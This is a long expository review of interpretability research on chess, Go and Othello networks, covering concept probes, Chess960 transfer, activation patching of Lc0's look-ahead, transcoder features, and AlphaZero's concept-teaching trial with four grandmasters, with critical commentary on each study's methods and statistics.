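None of these tests shows whether a concept carries over to unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) investigated this using Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. The paper studied a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but plays Chess960 much worse.

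The researchers took standard positions that experts had already sorted by theme, and had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They used three kinds of probe. The most accurate looks for a concept vector, a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Concept | Standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
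|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83 | 77 | 74 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 85 | 76 | 69 |
| Control of the centre | 77 | 73 | 75 |
| Knight outposts | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78 | 71 | 66 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86 | 75 | 76 |

Lomasov and colleagues report losses on Chess960 of 1.5 to 12 percentage points for the three probes, averaging about 8, although they describe the loss as 10–20%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts.

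The network's poor play at Chess960 supports them, since something it learned fails to carry over. But the probe could also be at fault. If most of the standard positions with a knight outpost also share a certain pawn structure, a probe fitted to them may respond partly to that structure. It will then fail on Chess960 even if the network recognises outposts. Different experts also labelled the two sets, and some of the loss may come from differences in what they counted as an example.

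The last column shows scores for probes fitted on Chess960, which could find a concept even if the network stores it differently there. These scores are also low, but with 40 examples of each concept and 1,024 activations to choose from, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so low scores are expected whether or not the network contains the concept. The score for control of the centre, which means the same thing in both forms of chess, fell least with all three probes. This is some evidence that simple concepts transfer.

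A better test would fit probes on tens of thousands of Chess960 positions for a concept that a program can label, such as a knight outpost. If these probes did as well as probes for standard chess, the concept would be present and the fault would lie in the original probe. If they did badly while the same kind of probes did well on standard chess, the case for memorised patterns would be much stronger. The test should also include an untrained network, because Lomasov and colleagues don't report that control and it is needed to tell how much of the 85% in standard chess comes from training.

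The second finding is that accuracy fell with depth, from 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as "alien". McGrath and colleagues had seen similar declines for a few concepts in AlphaZero, but left open whether the information was gone or only harder to read.

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) shows how misleading a linear probe can be here. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. Any information in the rebuilt board must therefore also have been in the 32 numbers. Yet as training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen, while a small neural network used as a probe did much better. Lomasov and colleagues also tried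 a neural probe, and its accuracy still fell in the later layers. But its accuracy on standard chess was only 57–67% to begin with, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. The later layers might hold concepts that human players don't use, or they might hold familiar ones in a more compressed form.

### Is a readable concept also a used one?

The main objection to probing is that a network may contain information that has no effect on its moves, so even a probe that works perfectly doesn't show that the network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation and might be detecting something that occurs alongside the concept instead of the concept itself.

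The tests in Hex show that the program can act on a concept, but not that it does so because of the information the probe found. Lovering and colleagues say that they ran no experiment to test this. In chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a network uses concepts. It measures how much the moves favoured by each layer would raise or lower the values of Stockfish 8's concepts, such as mobility. A layer might still favour moves that increase mobility for a reason other than mobility.

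*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of whatever rating the user selects, so its play can be varied without changing its weights. The study probes the network for 172 concepts at different ratings. In 93.6% of the positions in one test set, at least one concept marked something that the network handled wrongly at the low rating and correctly at the high one. This connects the concepts with the network's choices, but less firmly than the high percentage implies, because with 172 concepts there are many chances for one of them to fit.

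Researchers can settle the question only by intervening, which means changing the concept and seeing whether the play changes. They can change it on the board, in the activations or in the training data.

Testing a single concept by changing the board is difficult because one change can affect several chess concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that stands between its own king and an attacking piece. Moving the queen away would make it safe from capture but would also put the king in check, so the researchers could not tell which change affected the network.

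Changing the activations avoids this problem. Researchers can remove or strengthen the direction a probe has found and see how the move probabilities change. But the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, which would make its output meaningless. Pálsson and Björnsson also cite work on other networks in which later layers partly recovered the removed information and the removal damaged other useful information. A convincing experiment would therefore need a comparison with equally large changes in random directions. Researchers have used such interventions mainly to trace the steps a network takes to arrive at a move.

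Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position that showed a certain concept, and had each new version play 9,000 games against the normal one. An "advantage" in the table means that only one side has the piece or pair.

| Concept left out of training | Elo points lost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 31.6 | 3.8 |
| Bishop-pair advantage | 21.7 | 3.6 |
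| Rook-pair advantage | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Knight-pair advantage | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and leaving it out had no clear effect. Probes of the normal network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, yet leaving out the bishop pair reduced playing strength twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in strength was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when they used the drop in the probe's accuracy after retraining instead, and to 0.92 when they also switched to a neural probe. Subtracting the score of an untrained network, the standard control, didn't improve the correlation.

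Six concepts are too few to establish a general relationship. Leaving out positions also removes anything else the network could have learned from them, although the side effects seem limited. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, as expected. These results are still the clearest evidence that a top engine's strength depends partly on concepts that people can name. However, retraining takes a lot of compute, and it shows that the engine needs experience of a concept, but not how the network uses the concept to choose a move.

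Interventions don't address the other half of the objection, that a probe finds only what someone has labelled. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues describe the same limit in reading engine games by hand. McGrath and colleagues took a first step beyond their labels by using a program to split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. They could interpret some of these, including one in the third layer that counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, where AlphaZero's network determines its move.

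## Can the reasons for a move be read from the network's computation?

To see how a network uses a concept such as the bishop pair in a single decision, researchers run it on one position, change some of its activations partway through, and measure the effect on the move probabilities. If a move's probability falls, the choice depended on something in those activations.

The simplest change, called ablation, sets activations to zero, though the network may rarely produce zeros there. Activation patching replaces them with the activations that the same network computes for a slightly different position. In steering, researchers add or subtract a direction that they believe represents a concept, such as danger to the king.

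### Looking ahead without search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Lc0's policy looks ahead before any search starts. The network they studied is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, attention heads copy information between squares, and a small network then processes each square on its own.

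In one test position, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network chose the knight move only because it looked like a typical attacking move, its choice should not depend much on h4, since nothing happens there until the rook arrives.

The researchers made a small change elsewhere on the board that ruined the sacrifice. They chose changes that cut Lc0's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network's output, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player that looked further ahead. Then they ran Lc0 on the original position again and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

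They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

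One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. For each position, the head computes 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as the squares a knight can reach, and seem to compute what the piece will do after it lands. A probe predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

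Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in a special set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Lc0 solved and the weak network did not. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. The test did not include quiet positions, where players rely most on strategic principles.

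Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the same network processes moves further ahead. The fifth move of the best line, counting both sides' moves, often affected the network's choice of the first. Probes could still detect the seventh, but only weakly. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the network's computation at the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

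The network may find a winning line without playing it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, a check, a quiet rook move and finally the correct knight sacrifice. In 8,648 other puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. The solution was a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

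The researchers then steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Chess puzzles reward aggression, so the same steering might lose games in ordinary positions. But the experiment shows that look-ahead is only part of the reason for a move, since a later preference for safety can override it.

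### How a Go network reads ladders

Researchers have traced a rule that beginners learn in Go. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to its last liberty. Each escaping move gains too little room, so the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and the attacker captures the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group can usually escape, so the rule is to start a ladder only when there isn't one.

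Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, tested this on Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero (not to be confused with Leela Chess Zero). Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Leela Zero's network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, where a channel is a 19 by 19 grid of activations. Du copied channels from the boards with a breaker into the computation for the boards without one, and measured how much of the difference each copy reproduced:

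effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

Du copied channel 118 in the first five layers, changing only 1,805 numbers, and this had an effect of 79.9%. The typical probability of continuing the ladder therefore fell from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although there was no breaker on the board. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

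The mechanism Du traced is less general than the rule a person would use. It handles one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the others. A person needs only one rule because turning the board doesn't change a ladder. Information in this network travels at most two points per layer, or about ten points in five layers, so a breaker on the far side of the board must affect the choice by another route. xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves. Du tested only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone. Du also found 154 components that help produce the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

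Another finding in the study is surprising but of no use to a Go player, because it concerns the program rather than the game. Leela Zero stores its estimate of the pass move mostly along the top edge of its grids, but activity in the third row from the bottom also affects it. Du correctly predicted that a pattern of stones that makes moves in that row attractive would raise the probability of passing. The probability was two to three times as high as for the same pattern turned to face another side, although turning the board makes no difference in Go.

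### Splitting the network into features

Du and Jenner and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but finding reasons that nobody has thought of requires dividing the whole computation into parts that people can name. Single neurons, the network's smallest units, rarely work for this because many respond to several unrelated things.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split up a larger Lc0 network called BT4. For the part of each layer that processes squares one at a time, they trained a substitute called a transcoder. It converts the input x for one square into 16,384 features, keeps the 30 strongest, and uses those to imitate the original output:

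z = the 30 largest entries of W_E·x + b_E, with the rest set to zero

output ≈ W_D·z + b_D

The matrices W and constants b are learned in training. Since so few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one kind of thing. For the attention heads, the researchers trained sparse attention modules, whose features also show which squares the information came from. Both kinds of substitute explain over 60% of the variation in the outputs they replace, but in the worst cases a sizeable part is left unexplained.

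Lin and colleagues then looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it meant, and wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| What the feature marks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
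| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares that an enemy rook covers along its row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A queen exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The last feature misses nine out of ten threats that fit its description. The researchers suggest that the network divides such threats among several narrower features. If so, the description is too broad for this feature.

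Three chess players also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently the features responded to something recognisable. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, against 2.05 for raw neurons. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares the information came from. Most of what the players recognised was fairly simple, with average complexity ratings of only 2.25 for transcoder features, 2.54 for attention features and 1.45 for neurons.

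The researchers build what they call a reasoning pathway to connect the features with a move. They remove each active feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, 200 in their main example, and remove each of these again to see which later features change by more than 10%. They link each feature to the later ones it changes, which produces a graph from board features to the move.

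Pathways for different moves in the same position have little in common. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, measured as a share of all features in either set. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one of the moves. The network therefore seems to evaluate each move largely separately.

### Why BT4 missed a mate in one

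In the main example, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4's policy gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn. Such misses are rare, as BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles in a test.

The pathway for the mate contains two reasons that a chess player would also give. The first is that White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7, and cutting those links lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. The second is that Black's rook on f7 can't capture on h7 because a knight stands in the way. The feature for squares that the rook covers is active on the knight's square but not on h7. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

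They traced the mistake to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. The table shows the policy's probabilities after removing the pawn from the board, and after removing only the feature that marks the pawn while the pawn stays on the board.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn's feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
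| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The pawn protects the queen on h3. Lin and colleagues argue that the network therefore treats the queen as safe there and has less reason to move it. Removing the pawn's feature also shifts a warning about enemy checks from g2 to g7, which makes the pawn capture look riskier. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence.

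The evidence that the g2 pawn is responsible is strong, since changing the board and changing the activations had nearly the same effect. How the pawn leads to the wrong choice is less certain and still mostly unexplained. Removing the pawn's feature raised the probability of the mate by 62 percentage points, but steering against a feature that responds to the queen's protection raised it by only 3.6 points, and copying the warning to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

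The explanation also fits the puzzles in which an earlier Lc0 network gave up winning attacks for safe moves. In both cases the researchers learned about a weakness in the policy, which search can correct, rather than about chess. A rule based on such a weakness, such as ignoring your protected queen, would be poor advice.

### General procedures or many special cases?

People may be able to state a network's method briefly if it is a general procedure, but if the network relies on thousands of narrow heuristics, a complete account would be nearly as long as the network. The best evidence for narrow heuristics comes from Othello, a game in which players flip a line of enemy discs by trapping it between a newly placed disc and another of their own. The network Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves from records of random games, so it learned the rules but not how to play well.

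jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes a neuron that follows a very specific rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply anywhere else on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it. In three of the later layers, single neurons also recognise, almost without error, 75% of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. The analysis doesn't rule out that the network contains a short general algorithm as well.

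Some of these narrow rules may be copies of one general rule. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules of the same form, in which a certain number of discs lie in a certain direction before a disc of the other colour on a certain square. A person can replace them all with one sentence, as a Go player can with the four ladder mechanisms.

How many copies of a rule a network needs depends partly on its design. Leela Zero applies the same weights at every point of the board, so it doesn't need a separate ladder mechanism for each starting point, but nothing in its design makes it treat different directions alike. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves instead of a board, so it has to learn how the squares relate. Finding many narrow rules in a network is therefore weak evidence that the game has no general rule.

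Lc0 appears to combine general and specialised parts. The head L12H12 responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur in the first three moves of a line or later, which makes it more general than the Othello neuron. But it matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

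Unfamiliar positions provide a better test, because a general procedure should still work there. The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays much worse when the pieces start on shuffled squares, so at least part of its skill depends on familiar positions. The puzzles that Lc0 solves in an earlier layer and then gets wrong also suggest this dependence. Search of the kind that produces Lc0's training targets put 93% of its visits on the right move in these puzzles, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggests that such positions were absent from training and that the network applied a habit from ordinary games. Neither result shows that look-ahead itself fails in unfamiliar positions. Researchers could test this by repeating the patching experiments on shuffled starting positions and checking whether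 the squares of later moves still matter.

Another approach is to see what changes inside a network as its play improves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with Maia-3, a newer version of Maia-2, which imitates human players. Litman removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn, at rating settings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the heads' average layer, weighted by how much removing each head affected the move.

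This average moved deeper for every kind of move as the rating rose, even blunders. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at all ratings. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks and ended up with 30% of the total effect. One of these two closely follows the squares a knight can reach. In this case, better play came mainly from adding specialised parts to a simpler one.

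Litman found no clear difference in the size of the shift between mates in one, two and three, although longer mates should show a larger shift if stronger settings mainly looked further ahead. But Maia-3 isn't superhuman, and an engine may differ from a grandmaster in other ways than a club player differs from a beginner.

Go networks may not use a general procedure even to count liberties. In the discussion below Du's study, an expert Go player points to positions where Leela Zero can't tell that a large group has only one liberty left. The player suspects that the network has learned layers of heuristics that nearly always work. KataGo has a related weakness with ring-shaped groups.

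### From tactics to strategy

Most of the features and mechanisms found so far concern one piece, one square or the next few moves. This is partly because researchers chose puzzles with a single clear solution and labelled features with rules that a program could check square by square.

A few findings hint at broader reasons for a move. Lin and colleagues describe a middlegame in which only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage. The network BT4 prefers the sacrifice, while even a player rated above 2100 might choose a natural developing move instead. The pathway suggests that the sacrifice opens a file for White's rook, prepares a queen attack and helps White develop a bishop. These reasons are strategic, but they are the researchers' interpretation of features in a single position.

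In Othello, a disc is stable if no later move can flip it, and players aim to collect stable discs over the long term. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found features in Othello-GPT that seemed to mark stable discs, mainly in layers 2 to 4. The features differed between two runs of the analysis, and Du and colleagues concede that these features may reflect only arrangements of discs in corners and along edges. The network had also learned from random games, so nothing in its training favored stable discs.

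A strategic principle has to apply across many positions, so researchers would need to compare many pathways. They could start with advancing a pawn to h6 against a castled king, collecting thousands of positions where Lc0 prefers this move and similar ones where it doesn't. They would then look for features that influence the choice mainly in the first set. If one such feature became active whenever the enemy king had few squares to move to, that would support the idea that AlphaZero's attacks were aimed at restricting the king's mobility.

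The next step would be to remove that feature in new positions. If it represents a general principle, removing it should also make the network less likely to choose other moves that confine the king, such as the g-pawn advance that surprised Sadler. Researchers would then have to run engine games from the same positions to check that confining the king helps, since a network can consistently favor a bad move.

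The number of features makes the reasons for a move hard to read. BT4 has about 490,000 features across its layers, and about 57,600 are active in a single position, counting each square separately. Lin and colleagues report that language models still can't label the features reliably. A strategic idea may also have no feature of its own and instead depend on small contributions from hundreds of them.

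Tracing look-ahead further is unlikely to solve the problem. Cruz could barely detect the seventh move of a line, whereas an advanced pawn may not matter until the endgame. If the network encodes the usefulness of such a pawn, it probably does so in an evaluation of the position rather than in a sequence of moves. Pathways built for the policy could miss this evaluation, so researchers would also need to trace how the network computes its value output.

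## Can concepts unknown to people be found and taught?

A person who interprets a network's features has to recognise what each one responds to, so they can easily miss an idea that no player has ever had. Schut and colleagues instead generated candidate concepts from AlphaZero's choices between lines of play. They discarded candidates that a weaker network couldn't learn or that resembled human play, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn some of the rest from examples. They posted a preprint in October 2023 and published a revised version in a journal in March 2025.

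### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues use two overlapping circles to represent the concepts and abilities that people have (H) and those that the machine has (M). Researchers explore the overlap when they probe for labelled concepts such as king safety. Schut and colleagues instead look in M − H, which contains what the machine has and people don't. Their standard example is AlphaGo's move 37.

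Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning about familiar ideas as concepts unknown to people, so an old manoeuvre qualifies if it works in a position where no grandmaster would consider it. Most of their published examples are of this kind.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that carries over to new positions and contains nothing irrelevant. The method has to enforce both conditions.

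The concepts are also dynamic, meaning that they give a reason for a sequence of moves. Bringing the pieces across to the other wing is a dynamic concept because it only shows over several moves, whereas having both bishops is static because it can be identified from a single position.

### From a search tree to a vector

The method starts with a position and AlphaZero's search tree for it. The search settles on one line of play, and the tree also contains lines that it rejected because they had lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero chose its line because of some concept, the positions along that line should contain more of the concept than the positions along a rejected one. If v is the concept vector and z holds a layer's activations for a position, v·z measures how much of the concept the position contains. The researchers then solve this problem:

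minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the activations after t moves of the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small forces most entries to zero, which implements the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. If the concept concerns only one of the players, the inequality applies only to every second position.

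As printed, the inequality also holds when every entry of v is zero, so a working program has to demand some gap between the two lines. Let the gap be at least 1, and let the layer have only three activations. With invented numbers, two steps could look like this:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | +0.5, −0.4, +0.4 |

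Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is higher in the chosen line at step 1 and in the rejected line at step 2, and the third is the reverse. The solution is v = (2, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 1.2 and 1.8 and the rejected line scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The vector (3, 1, 1) would also keep the scores far enough apart, but its entries add up to 5 instead of 2.

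AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. The rejected line then contains more of the concept, and the inequality is reversed. Reversing it only changes the sign of v, so a plan that builds something up is mathematically indistinguishable from one that prevents its opposite. When two lines are about equally good, AlphaZero's choice between them is uninformative, so the researchers leave out pairs with similar values and visit counts. They also add rejected lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on, which makes it harder for a vector to fit by accident or to mix several ideas.

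Even then, finding a vector that fits is very weak evidence of a general concept. A line of ten positions supplies a few dozen inequalities, and the layer the study mainly used has 16,384 activations, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if what led AlphaZero to choose the line applies nowhere else. Schut and colleagues expect this and say that many of their vectors represent known concepts or ones that apply to a single position. Whether the vectors left after filtering represent general concepts depends on the filters.

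### Can a weaker network learn it?

The researchers looked for candidate concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These disagreements probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training. But the stronger version's preference isn't always right. A 75-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%, so the weaker version's move may be just as good in some of these positions.

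For each candidate they then collected prototypes, which are further positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set. The pupil was the latest version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It could play chess but seemed not to use the concept. They trained it to bring its move probabilities closer to the final version's on the teaching set, then counted how often the two versions preferred the same move on the test set.

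As a control, other pupils studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil agreed with the teacher as often as a version that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. The test positions were new to the pupil, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

The control also showed that pupils that had studied prototypes did better even on random positions than pupils that had studied random positions. The pupils must have learned something generally useful from the prototypes, so the gain on a concept's own test positions includes some of this general improvement.

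The stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues report this figure for the search for a pupil that didn't already know the concept, so it doesn't show how many candidates failed because what the pupil learned didn't carry over to new positions.

### Is it absent from human play?

The remaining candidates had to differ from what people play. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set and compared what was left over:

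novelty(k) = squared error with k human directions − squared error with k AlphaZero directions

Suppose a layer has two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.36, so the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error for every number of directions, k, that the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would have reached the novelty filter and 17 or 18 would have passed it.

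The filter favours candidates because their vectors came from AlphaZero's games. Directions taken from those games should reconstruct the vectors better than directions from human games, even when the idea is familiar to people. Extracting vectors from human games with the same method and counting how many pass would help show the size of this bias. The filter also compares a concept only with what people have played, so it may pass an idea that players know well but seldom get the chance to use.

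Schut and colleagues support their picture of machine-only knowledge with another comparison, which they also used to decide which layers to search. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions it spans. For example, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) point the same way and have a rank of 1, and adding (0.1, 0.5) raises it to 2. The ranks for 17,184 positions were:

| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
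|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those from human games, or about 5% more. The boards don't span more directions, so the difference arises inside the network. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack, and searched layers 19 and 23 for them.

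Additional directions are not necessarily new concepts. If AlphaZero often reaches a type of position that people avoid, those positions can add directions without involving a new idea. The equal input ranks don't rule this out, because the layers in between transform the boards in ways that a count of input directions doesn't capture. A new idea could also be an unusual combination of directions that human games already span, which wouldn't raise the rank. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures what that network computes about human games and doesn't show what the players were thinking.

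### The trial with four grandmasters

The journal version does not name the participants. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has won a world title in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on other studies of AlphaZero, so its play can't have been new to him.

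The trial had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or final phase. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept, and no two players studied the same set of concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, apparently counting the repeated ones twice.

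A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The counts below come from the journal version and the percentages from the preprint.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Preprint's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

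The two versions differ slightly on the fourth player's score after the lesson. The preprint gives 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles, while the journal gives 7 of 15, or 47%. In total, the preprint's percentages correspond to about 13 of 52 puzzles solved before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The journal's counts add up to 13 of 52 before and 24 of 51 after, a rise from 25% to 47%.

If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the answers come from only four people and the puzzles come in groups.

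Schut and colleagues also break the results down by concept. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 would make this very strong evidence of improvement, but it looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, however the puzzles are distributed. With that correction, the average gain is still statistically significant by the usual test, though not by much. It isn't significant by a cruder test that only counts gains against losses, 8 to 2 (p = 0.11).

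The journal article describes the trial as a proof of concept and calls for a larger one. The abstract printed with it says that machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level", while the abstract on the Oxford research group's page for *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes "a preliminary human study". The second description is more accurate, since the trial had four players and 103 answers.

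### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a certain concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the early puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster played the bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5. Black's natural reply is to attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

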